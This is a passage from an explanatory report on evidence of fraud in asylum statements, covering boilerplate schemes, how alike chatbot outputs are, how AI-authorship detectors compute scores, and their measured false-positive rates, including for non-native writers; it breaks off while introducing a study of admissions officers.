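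Similar schemes have come to light in other places and in later years. In Los Angeles, investigators linked two immigration consultants to more than 800 asylum applications filed since 2000. The indictment alleged that the pair charged about $6,500 to prepare and file an application falsely claiming religious persecution. In New York, two married attorneys and a writer who worked with them pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to commit asylum fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

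An officer who reads one file at a time can easily miss such a scheme. GAO visited eight asylum offices and found that fraud officers at three were photocopying applications and keeping paper files to look for patterns. In an earlier GAO survey, 61% of asylum officers said there was a great need to scan applications and use software to spot boilerplate. In October 2018, USCIS showed GAO a new tool for detecting fraud patterns. Software that connects hundreds of nearly identical stories to one office can give investigators a useful lead.

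Text similarity can't establish how many of the stories are false. The attorneys and preparers charged in Operation Fiction Writer had filed 5,773 applications with USCIS, which granted asylum to 829 of the applicants, or about 14%. Immigration courts granted it to another 3,709 people connected to the defendants, including some whom USCIS had referred to court. GAO states in its footnotes that the number of fraudulent claims among these cases is unknown.

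Some of the claims may well have been true. Convicting someone of conspiracy to commit immigration fraud doesn't require proof that every application they filed was false. According to court documents quoted by Christianity Today, the firms' clients had "in many cases" not suffered persecution, so others may have. A person with a genuine claim might have chosen one of these firms because its staff spoke Chinese or because a neighbor recommended it, without knowing what the firm did for others. The stock stories were believable because Chinese authorities did force women to have abortions and persecute followers of Falun Gong, and genuine victims would have told stories that fit the same patterns.

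A preparer may also have added false material to a true claim. South China Morning Post's *Chinese clients of New York ‘asylum mill’ lawyers may face deportation threat* describes a government review of more than 13,000 cases handled by people convicted after the investigation, and says that clients may have followed advice to "exaggerate or fabricate". Exaggerating a true claim is different from inventing one, and RAIO's training allows officers to believe part of an applicant's testimony while rejecting another part. False statements may also concern matters other than persecution. According to the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration, prosecutors in 2018 accused a Queens attorney of making false statements on more than 180 asylum applications, including some about clients' criminal histories, locations and accounts of persecution.

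The law firm's name doesn't always show who wrote a statement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, three paralegals sentenced for asylum fraud in New York had worked at one Broadway firm and also done work for others. Statements under different attorneys' names may therefore have the same writer, and one firm may have both honest and dishonest writers. A preparer's conviction is a good reason to re-examine a client's file, but the client's own evidence is a better guide to whether the story is true.

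### When two people use the same chatbot

People who have never shared a preparer, a language or a city can still produce similar texts if they use the same chatbot. Many applicants already use chatbots. In the 2025 admissions round that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero labeled at least one essay as AI-written for 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones.

To measure how similar AI answers are, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers using sentence embeddings. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2.

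Some of the matches were word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Much of the measured similarity between AI answers comes from responding to the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined pairs of AI answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither team compared the AI answers with people's answers to the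 same requests, so it is hard to say how much more alike the AI answers are than human ones would be.

This finding is also relevant to asylum applications that people write without AI, because every applicant answers the same questions on the same form. If human statements get similarity scores like those of the AI answers, a threshold of 0.7 on that embedding model would link about half of all pairs that tell different stories.

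Switching to another chatbot may not make a text much more distinctive. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models learn such preferences during pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn from a huge body of text. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that included one comparing time to a sandwich. The model still chose a river in 48% of its answers and did not pick up the sandwich comparison. This changed only when the set included five to seven copies of that example. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, which may be why the models give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts could reliably make the answers more varied,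 but someone who wants help with an official form has little reason to ask for unusual English.

These experiments asked models to write from scratch, whereas an honest applicant would supply the facts. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked three models to edit 86 essays on self-driving cars, written by university students in 2021, using an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had changed the essays slightly and in different directions. The models' edits changed them much more and in a common direction, even when the researchers asked for only minimal changes. The models often removed anecdotes and colloquial phrases. In an earlier experiment by Padmakumar and He, summarized in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), people who wrote essays with a model trained on human feedback also produced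 more similar texts.

Researchers disagree about whether AI polishing preserves a writer's meaning. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that it made people's styles less varied but kept their meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues found substantial changes in meaning, even when they asked only for grammar corrections. In either case, AI polishing would make separate writers sound more alike.

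These experiments suggest how two honest asylum applicants could trigger a flag, though none of the experiments used asylum statements. Suppose F tells a chatbot that soldiers took him from a market and held him for three days without food. G tells it that her husband's family beat her and the police refused to help. Both ask for a statement in good English. The chatbot keeps their facts but ends both statements with the same sentence: "The experience left me traumatized and in constant fear for my life, and I had no choice but to flee." Fingerprinting software set to catch every shared run of eight words would find this 20-word sentence. If the chatbot varied the wording, software that uses embeddings could still match the two sentences.

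F and G would also find it harder to explain the match than two clients of the same preparer. They can't name a person whose other files an officer could check, and the chatbot may have removed the odd details and personal phrases that would have set their accounts apart. If they had saved their conversations, they could show what each originally typed. A dishonest preparer could ask the same chatbot for 40 differently worded versions of one false story. Chatbots may therefore weaken similar wording as evidence of fraud, since they can make honest statements more alike and help dishonest preparers vary the wording of false ones.

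## How AI-authorship detectors produce a score

An AI-authorship detector examines only the text it is given, because a chatbot's answer usually has no copied source to find. Some detectors calculate how predictable the words are to a language model. Others are classifiers, programs trained on many labeled examples of human and AI text to tell the two apart.

### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, based on the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicted a text. Software takes the probability of each word that actually appears, averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and then reverses the logarithm:

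log PPL = −(1/L) Σ log P(word i | earlier words)

Here L is the number of words. Take two sentences, "I feared for my life" and "I feared for my goats", with invented probabilities for the words after "I":

| Word | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| feared | 1/100 | 4.61 |
| for | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| my | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| life | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| goats | 1/5,000 | 8.52 |

The four words ending in "life" average 1.84, which gives a perplexity of 6.3. This is about the same average uncertainty as choosing each word from six equally likely options. Ending the sentence with "goats" instead raises the average to 3.80 and the perplexity to about 45.

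Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so their prose usually has low perplexity, and a simple detector flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold. Emi and Spero (2024) write in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that the first version of GPTZero also used "burstiness", the variation in perplexity across a text.

But people write predictable sentences too. *Who Wrote This?* points out that someone writing in a second language may rely on a small vocabulary and familiar constructions, and that technical fields encourage standard phrasing. A frightened person might write "I feared for my life", which is also easy for a model to predict. In the 2023 study of non-native English writers by Liang and colleagues, the essays that all seven detectors wrongly flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich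 the essays' vocabulary, perplexity rose and the average false-positive rate fell from 61.3% to 11.6%.

Perplexity is also misleading when a text appears many times in a model's training data. Emi and Spero give the Declaration of Independence as an example of human writing on which perplexity-based methods fail.

AI text can also have high perplexity when the prompt is odd. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector scores the answer without the prompt that makes "capybara" and "astrophysicist" a likely pair, so a perplexity threshold alone would classify the text as human.

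### Comparing two models

Hans and colleagues designed their detector, Binoculars, to correct for unusual subjects. It compares a text's perplexity with the perplexity that a machine's own word choices would have at the same points in the text. The software runs two closely related models. At each position, it calculates how surprising a word drawn from the first model's predictions would be, on average, to the second model. The average over the whole text is the log cross-perplexity, and the score is a ratio:

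B = log PPL / log X-PPL

Suppose that after "I feared for my", the first model gives "life" and "family" a probability of 1/2 each, while the second gives them 1/2 and 1/8. The second model's negative logarithms for the two words are 0.69 and 2.08. The expected surprise is their average, weighted by the first model's probabilities, which is 1.39. The ratio at this position is 0.69/1.39, or 0.5, if the text continues with "life", and 8.52/1.39, or 6.1, if it continues with "goats", which the second model gives a probability of about 1/5,000. The real calculation averages both quantities over all the words before dividing.

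Human text scores about 1 on average, and Binoculars labels anything below 0.901 as machine text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, so it was correctly labeled as machine text despite its odd subject. But the US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the 11 famous texts the researchers tried scored below the threshold. Hans and colleagues explain that the score predicts how likely it is that a similar language model could have generated the text. A model can easily generate the Constitution, even though people wrote it.

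A related method, DetectGPT, replaces some of a text's words with alternatives generated by a model and measures how the text's probability changes. AI text consists largely of words that a model rates as probable, so most replacements make the text less probable. Replacements in human text tend to change its probability less. Fast-DetectGPT applies the same idea with far less computation.

These methods need no labeled examples, but their scores depend on the models used to calculate them. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT performed poorly on text from newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and attributes this to the older models used for scoring. Adam and colleagues developed GPTZero, a competing product, and they ran Binoculars with a pair of Llama 2 models from 2023. Researchers can substitute newer pairs, as *SPADE* (2026) does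 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from texts whose origin its developers know. Some classifiers use features that people choose. In an experiment on test essays, for example, Hao used an old model, GPT-2, to calculate each essay's overall perplexity and the spread of perplexity across its sentences, then trained a program to combine these numbers into a score. Other classifiers are neural networks that learn from the raw text. Hao reports that these are usually slightly more accurate, but harder to explain and more likely to fail on new kinds of writing. Hao also finds that asking a chatbot whether it wrote an essay produces many false positives and false negatives.

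Pangram uses a neural network. Its developers started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier and held back roughly four million for testing. For each human document in the training set, they asked a language model for a "mirror" with a similar subject and length, such as a review of the same business with the same star rating and about the same number of words. Without these mirrors, the network might have learned that short reviews are human and long essays are AI. The developers also removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay" from the AI text.

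Adding more documents at random stopped helping, because most were easy to classify. Emi and Spero instead concentrated on "hard negatives", human texts that the classifier had wrongly labeled as AI:

1. They trained a first version on about 360,000 examples.
2. They ran it over the large pool of human documents and collected its false positives.
3. They took up to 10,000 of these for each kind of writing, generated an AI mirror of each, and added both to the training set.
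4. They retrained the classifier, and repeated the process for as long as it improved.

The false-positive rate on the documents held back for testing fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, although these documents came from the same collections as the training documents. Emi and Spero left email out of training to see how the method would handle unfamiliar writing, and they report false-positive rates of both 0% and 0.8% for email. They had only 23,000 pieces of student writing, too few to search for hard negatives (human writing that the detector easily mistakes for AI writing).

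A classifier can also learn to rely on differences in its training examples that have nothing to do with authorship. In one collection that Adam and colleagues describe, the human scientific papers were entirely in lower case, with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI papers had normal formatting. A network trained on them could score well by checking for capital letters. GPTZero's developers look for such flaws and fix them before training, but subtler ones are harder to find.

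Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues looked for this problem in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), using classifiers based on 30 features of language. The classifiers did well on the collections they were trained on but much worse on other kinds of writing and on text from other AI models. The most influential features also differed between collections, which suggests that the classifiers had partly learned to recognize the collections. Commercial networks may suffer less from this because they train on far more varied text, but neither Pangram's 2024 list of training material nor GPTZero's 2026 list has a category for asylum statements or other legal declarations. Good results on essays and reviews are therefore weak evidence of how either product would perform on such documents.

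### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical signal that an AI developer adds while the model is writing. One common design makes the model favor a secret set of "green" tokens. If half of all tokens are green, a 200-token passage without a watermark should contain about 100 of them, and 140 would be very unlikely by chance. An institution can check for a watermark only if the developer added one and shares the list of green tokens or a tool that uses it. The signal must also survive any editing, and Hao notes that even modest paraphrasing can erase it. Many models have no watermark, and one can't be added to a text afterward, so most disputed texts can't be checked this way. Finding a watermark is good evidence that a particular model produced the words, but its absence doesn't show that a person wrote them.

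### The limit on any detector

Even an ideal detector would make mistakes if people and AI sometimes produced the same text. *Who Wrote This?* calculates the smallest possible error by assuming that, before the text is examined, a human and an AI are equally likely to have written it, and that the detector has the exact probability of each producing every possible text.

Suppose there are only three possible texts, and that people and AI each write 100 essays:

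| Text | Human essays | AI essays | Best guess | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | Human | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | AI | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 50 | AI | 10 |

The detector does best by attributing each text to the source that produces it more often, so it misclassifies the essays that came from the other source. It gets 50 of the 200 essays wrong, an error rate of 25%. Better software could not reduce this rate, because the 30 people who wrote text 2 submitted the same words as the AI.

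To write this as a formula, let P_H(x) and P_A(x) be the probabilities that the human and AI sources produce text x. Each source accounts for half the essays, so text x adds half of the smaller probability to the error:

R = ½ Σ min{P_H(x), P_A(x)}

The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half the gap between them:

min{a, b} = ½(a + b − |a − b|)

Each source's probabilities add up to 1. Summing over all texts therefore gives

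Σ min{P_H(x), P_A(x)} = 1 − ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

The last term, half the sum of the gaps, is the total variation distance, or TV. It measures how different the two sources are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no text in common). The smallest possible average error is therefore

R = ½(1 − TV)

In the example, the gaps are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so TV is 0.5 and the error is ½ × 0.5, or 25%. If TV were 0, the detector could do no better than tossing a coin. Perfect detection requires a TV of 1, which would mean that no person could write anything an AI might write.

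The formula counts a false accusation and a missed AI essay as equally bad. Forty of the 50 mistakes in the example are human essays that the detector flags. If a university flagged only text 3, false accusations would fall from 40 to 10, but missed AI essays would rise from 10 to 50, and total mistakes would rise to 60.

This limit depends on how much the two sources overlap, and a longer text can give the detector more evidence, so the limit doesn't show that detection must fail. Suppose each essay consisted of several passages, each chosen independently with the probabilities in the example. The smallest possible error would fall from 25% with one passage to 17.5% with two, 13.3% with three, and below 1% with 20. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars detected more AI text as documents got longer.

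Real passages aren't independent, however. A person who writes stiff, simple English in the first paragraph will probably do so in the tenth, so later paragraphs may only repeat the same misleading clue. More text also helps less when someone has paraphrased AI output to sound human, because paraphrasing makes it more similar to human writing.

Human writing has no single fixed pattern, but the formula also assumes that it does. A novelist, a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language choose words very differently. AI writing also varies with the model, the prompt and later editing. Suppose a second group produces the three texts 20%, 40% and 40% of the time. The detector from the example would flag 80% of their essays, compared with 40% of the first group's. Even a detector designed for the second group would have an average error of at least 45%, because their writing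 is so close to the AI's.

Variation between groups helps explain why studies of detectors can disagree. *Who Wrote This?* contrasts Liang and colleagues' results with those of detectors built for Graduate Record Examination essays. The essay detectors separated human from ChatGPT writing almost perfectly and showed no evidence of disadvantaging non-native speakers. They handled one kind of essay, written under similar conditions, while Liang and colleagues tested general-purpose detectors.

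### What "98% AI" means

A displayed percentage can be any of these:

- A model score. The software turns an output of 0.98 into 98%. A higher number means that the text looks more like AI, but it doesn't follow that AI wrote 98% of the texts with that score.
- A share of the text, as with Turnitin's percentage.
- A calibrated probability. Among texts that receive 98%, AI really did write about 98%. This holds only for a group of texts like the one the developer used for calibration, and the figure would be lower where AI writing is rarer.

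The percentages from Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram don't all measure the same thing:

| Product | What the percentage measures | What 98% AI means |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | Share of evaluated sentences | 98% of those sentences scored above the cutoff |
| GPTZero | Estimated probability for the whole document | The model gives the "AI" label a probability of 98% |
| Pangram | Share of the document | The software classifies 98% of the document as entirely AI-generated |

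Turnitin's percentage would be the same whether the flagged sentences scored barely above the cutoff or close to 1, so a high percentage need not mean high confidence. The software evaluates only continuous prose and ignores lists, tables and references, so in a 2,000-word report with 500 words of prose, the percentage describes only those 500. Turnitin also warns that its result for a text of a few hundred words will be mostly "all or nothing", so a short essay that mixes human and AI writing could be labelled entirely AI.

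The meaning of GPTZero's percentage has changed. *DUPE* (2024) quotes the company's earlier definition of its "AI Probability" as the "probability this text was entirely written by AI". GPTZero now gives three probabilities, one each for AI, human and mixed documents.

GPTZero then adjusts the probabilities before showing them. Because many users never set a threshold, the adjustment changes low-confidence "AI" and "mixed" results to "human". It is also meant to bring the stated confidence closer to the actual accuracy, but on 27,000 documents the average gap between the two fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 percentage points. GPTZero's 98% is therefore an estimated probability that can be off by several points, even on the company's own test documents.

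Adam and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Pangram, say Pangram's programming interface gives the percentages of a document that are AI-generated, AI-assisted and human, along with an overall label based on an internal threshold. These percentages don't show how confident the software is in that label.

A percentage also depends on the version of the software. Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection Capabilities* describes an older method that divided a paper into overlapping segments of a few hundred words and averaged their scores. In October 2026, Turnitin changed its English model to better locate where a text switches between human and AI writing. According to Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, a May 2026 update to the Spanish model left existing reports unchanged, and instructors had to resubmit a paper to get a new score. Orion Newby's Adelphi essay got 100% before the October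 2026 change, so it might not get the same score today.

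## Measured error rates of AI-authorship detectors

A measured error rate applies only to the detector version and texts tested, and vendors keep updating their detectors. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best commercial detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human texts overall and caught nearly all AI text generated from a plain prompt. They missed much more AI text when the model had imitated a real author's style. Some older and freely available detectors flagged most human writing, and several of the highest error rates come from tests of second-language writing.

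### Human texts wrongly flagged

Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI that were available in June 2026. The test included 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each, split equally among blogs, fiction and scientific papers, with five passages from each writer. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written. OriginalityAI flagged 19, or 3.8%, and 16 of those were fiction. The writers were well known, so the results may not hold for students or asylum applicants. Their work had also been online for years, and detector developers could have trained on some of it.

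In 2025, Jabarian and Imas used a larger collection, with 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 passages, while a freely available detector built on the language model RoBERTa flagged 95%. But half of the passages come from novels published before 2000, so the totals are weak evidence about the kinds of writing that get people accused, such as admissions essays.

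Jabarian and Imas set a separate threshold for each detector in each genre, choosing the one with the largest gap between the share of AI text caught and the share of human text flagged. At these thresholds, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.5% of human-written novel excerpts but 2.4% of human-written Amazon reviews, which averaged only 80 words. OriginalityAI wrongly flagged 0.3% of novel excerpts and 2.2% of restaurant reviews, while Pangram's rate stayed below 1% in every genre. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and OriginalityAI returned an error message instead of a score for some passages.

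These figures are close to a best case because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same passages they used to measure the errors. The thresholds also varied widely by type of writing. Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A university that uses one default setting for every kind of writing would probably see more false positives or more false negatives.

OriginalityAI flagged 10% of Epoch AI's fiction passages but only 0.3% of the novel excerpts in the earlier study. The 2026 version also caught nearly all the AI text that came from plain prompts, whereas the 2025 version had missed many passages by Claude Opus 4. The vendor may have adjusted the software to catch more AI text, accepting more false positives as a result. But the two tests used different passages and prompts, so comparing them can't establish whether it did.

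Isley and colleagues came closest to a real high-stakes decision, because they tested essays that people had submitted with 7,462 applications over six years. In the three application rounds before ChatGPT could have had much effect, Pangram's "AI" label wrongly flagged 0.3% of applicants on average, and GPTZero's high-confidence label wrongly flagged 0.8%. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software.

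| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold of 0.5 | 1,992 passages | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI, default settings | 495 passages | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Isley and colleagues, per essay | Essays from 2020–2022 | 0.0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | Not tested |
| Isley and colleagues, per applicant | Applicants from 2020–2022 | 0.3% | 0.8% | Not tested |

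As with GPTZero, counting Pangram's "mixed" label as a flag raised the error rate sharply, to 6.3% of applicants in 2020, 7.2% in 2021 and 11.9% in 2022. An honest applicant's risk of being flagged depended far more on which labels counted as a flag than on the choice of detector.

The two products also gave different results for recent applicants. In the 2025 round, GPTZero flagged 56% of them and Pangram 46%, so at least one applicant in ten was flagged by GPTZero but not by Pangram. The earlier false-positive rates are too low to explain a gap that large. The researchers could not tell whether Pangram missed AI essays or GPTZero had a higher false-positive rate on essays from 2025 than on older ones.

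The way an office prepares its files can affect the result. Before running the detectors, Isley and colleagues removed page headers, repeated essay questions and stray formatting from the converted documents. The cleanup changed the labels on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from "AI" to another label. An office that pastes in the whole file could flag an applicant partly because of questions the office wrote.

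According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram's developers warn in their documentation for version 4.1 about errors from PDF conversion. They also place reference sections and AI translations outside the product's scope. Version 4.1 is newer than any version in the table.

Invisible characters can also affect a detector's accuracy. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, trained a Czech detector that correctly classified 72% of essays by native-speaking pupils. When they replaced the non-breaking spaces in those essays with ordinary ones, the figure fell to 42%.

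### What zero errors can prove

A detector that flags none of 495 human passages may still make mistakes. If its true false-positive rate is p and the passages are independent, the probability that it flags none of n passages is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A detector that wrongly flags 0.2% of human texts, or one in 500, would have a 37% chance (0.998⁴⁹⁵) of flagging none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages.

A common way to express the remaining uncertainty is to find the error rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

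(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 495 passages, the limit is 3/495, or 0.6%. The test is good evidence against rates above 0.6%, but it can't distinguish a rate of 0.5% from zero.

The calculation also assumes that the passages are independent, but Epoch AI notes that its human passages aren't fully independent because it took five from each author. A detector that classifies one of a novelist's passages correctly will probably classify the other four correctly too, so those four add less information than passages by four other authors would.

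A standard correction divides the number of passages by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passages per author and ρ is the correlation between results for the same author. With five passages per author and a correlation of 0.5, the 495 passages count as 495/3, or 165, independent passages, and the limit rises to 1.8%. If all five passages by an author always got the same result, there would be only 99 independent observations, and the limit would be 3%. The actual correlation is unknown and can't be estimated from a test with no errors.

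*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports another clean result. Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts in a random sample from RAID, a public collection for testing detectors. They also caught all 200 AI texts that the researchers generated with newer models. The human sample was smaller than Epoch AI's, so it leaves room for a higher error rate:

| Test with no false positives | Independent texts | Highest rate still plausible |
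|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI, if all passages are independent | 495 | 0.6% |
| Epoch AI, with a correlation of 0.5 | 165 | 1.8% |
| Epoch AI, if only authors count | 99 | 3.0% |
| Jabarian and Imas, Pangram at a threshold of 0.5 | 1,992 | 0.15% |

Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 for the company's own detector, with some variation between kinds of writing. To confirm a rate that low, an outside tester would need about 30,000 independent human texts without an error. The admissions data suggest a higher rate. Applicants submitted five essays each, so wrongly flagging 0.3% of applicants corresponds to roughly 6 essays in 10,000, which is still low but several times the company's figure.

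The same limit applies to Jabarian and Imas's proposal that institutions choose the highest false-positive rate they will accept and then set each detector's threshold to meet it. With a cap of 0.01%, Pangram still missed only about 1% of text from most of the AI models. But one false positive among 1,992 human-written passages is a rate of 0.05%, so a detector could meet the cap only by making none. Even then, its true false-positive rate could be 15 times the cap. An institution that wants such a strict cap needs a much larger set of passages to check whether a detector meets it.

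GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's human-written passages, compared with 0.7% in the 2025 study. If its true false-positive rate on those passages had also been 0.7%, it would have had about a 3% chance of flagging none. The newer version has probably improved, or the new passages were easier to classify, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Non-native English writers

Much of the concern about non-native writers goes back to an early study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). It tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91, so an instructor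 who kept trying detectors until one flagged a suspected essay could have accused almost any of the TOEFL writers.

The researchers attributed the flags on the TOEFL essays to narrow vocabulary, because the flag rate fell when ChatGPT enriched the wording. When they had ChatGPT simplify the eighth-graders' word choices to resemble a non-native speaker's, the flag rate rose from 5% to 57%. Flags on these simplified essays were not simply mistakes, since ChatGPT had rewritten them. But ChatGPT had also rewritten the TOEFL essays whose flag rate fell, so AI involvement alone can't explain the changes.

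The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and the comparison essays from American schoolchildren, so differences in age, task and topic may have contributed to the gap. Liang and colleagues call their samples relatively small and note that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model that was already old in 2023.

Al Ali and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The gap had narrowed since 2023 but was still large. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with how predictable the essays were, so something else must have triggered these flags. The essays have been public since 2023, and if Plagramme's developers trained on them, the detector would do worse on similar essays it had never seen.

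The same researchers found no consistent disadvantage for people writing in Czech as a second language. Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by learners and 1% of essays by native-speaking pupils, in samples of up to 100 each, and the difference could easily be chance. The learners' essays were harder for a language model to predict than the pupils', apparently because of grammatical mistakes. The researchers suggest that mistakes affect predictability more than a limited vocabulary does in Czech because its word endings are so complicated. In English, someone who writes simple but correct sentences might be more likely to be flagged by a perplexity-based detector than someone who makes many mistakes.

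In the US admissions study, Isley and colleagues report in a footnote that they found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. A gap as large as the one in 2023 would have been obvious, but a smaller one might have been missed, at least among the test-takers, because only 1,580 applicants submitted a language score over all six years. If half of them applied before ChatGPT, a false-positive rate of 0.8% would have produced about six false flags. The applicants were also seeking places in a competitive master's program and could revise their essays at home, so they probably wrote better English than many asylum seekers.

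Text length may explain part of the disagreement. After the 2023 study, Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That paper also suggests that detectors may mistake autistic people's writing for AI, but it cites only anecdotal evidence.

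Recent publications still report high error rates. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review on medical students, gives a median false-positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native writers across six experiments. These rates are much closer to the 2023 results than to those of the best current products, so an administrator who relied on the review alone would probably overestimate those products' error rates.

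*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used the largest collection of documents and found the widest range of false-positive rates. The 135,389 documents were by non-native English writers and came from Wordvice, an editing company where Jeong works. More than a third were for admissions, and about half were academic papers. The researchers ran 13 freely available detectors on each document before and after a professional editor revised it. On the unedited documents from before ChatGPT's release, false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for a method called log-rank.

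Much of that range reflects where the researchers set the threshold. They converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting the threshold for each detector. Log-rank takes each word's position on a language model's list of likely next words and averages the logarithms of those positions. After the conversion, the 0.5 threshold flagged any text with an average below 5.5, which corresponds roughly to the 245th position on the list. The typical document averaged about 1.5, or the fourth or fifth position, so the threshold would probably flag almost any fluent English, whoever wrote it.

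The study also had no native writers for comparison, so its results don't show whether the detectors wrongly flag non-native writers more often. One of its detectors, a version of RoBERTa, flagged 93% of the unedited documents. The RoBERTa detector that Jabarian and Imas tested, which may have been the same one, flagged 95% of a collection made up largely of English novels and news articles. A detector that flags nearly everyone is useless, but it isn't necessarily biased against non-native writers.

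The editing results are stronger evidence that style affects the score, because each document's author and subject stayed the same. Professional editing lowered the false-positive rate of the MAGE detector from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. A researcher who pays for help with English might therefore be more or less likely to be falsely flagged, depending on the detector.

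| Test | Non-native writing | Detectors | Flagged | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 91 TOEFL essays | Seven from 2023 | 61% on average | 5% of US eighth-graders' essays |
| Al Ali and colleagues | The same TOEFL essays | Plagramme | 23% | 0% of the same US essays |
| Al Ali and colleagues | Czech learners' essays | Plagramme | 2% | 1% of native pupils' essays |
| Isley and colleagues | Essays by international applicants | GPTZero and Pangram | No gap found | Domestic applicants |
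| Park and colleagues | Papers, admissions essays and other documents | 13 freely available | 0–100% | None |

These results suggest that the leading commercial detectors are now much fairer to fluent non-native writers than the 2023 detectors were. The results are less reassuring for short texts and for people with limited English. None of these studies tested asylum statements, so there is no sound basis for applying an error rate from admissions essays to an asylum applicant who wrote a statement alone in a third language.

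Testing a detector on writing from the setting where it will be used can reveal such problems and sometimes reduce them. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, an open Pangram model was set to flag 1% of the human text in a benchmark. It flagged 4.5% of older English-only web pages and 28.5% of older bilingual ones. Some of the bilingual pages may have contained machine translation, which was common before ChatGPT.

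*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that, in a test of detectors on Kazakh text, resetting the threshold using local human writing cut false flags from 76 to 8 per 1,000 passages. The sample was small, so the true rate after the change could be anywhere from 1 to 37 per 1,000. An institution that makes this adjustment also needs to check how much AI text it now misses.

### How well admissions officers recognize AI writing

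An institution that distrusts detectors might rely on experienced readers instead. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays from 2023 and 2024 on a six-point scale, from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". GPTZero had labeled half the essays as AI and half as human. One officer finished only 60, so the study collected 460 ratings.

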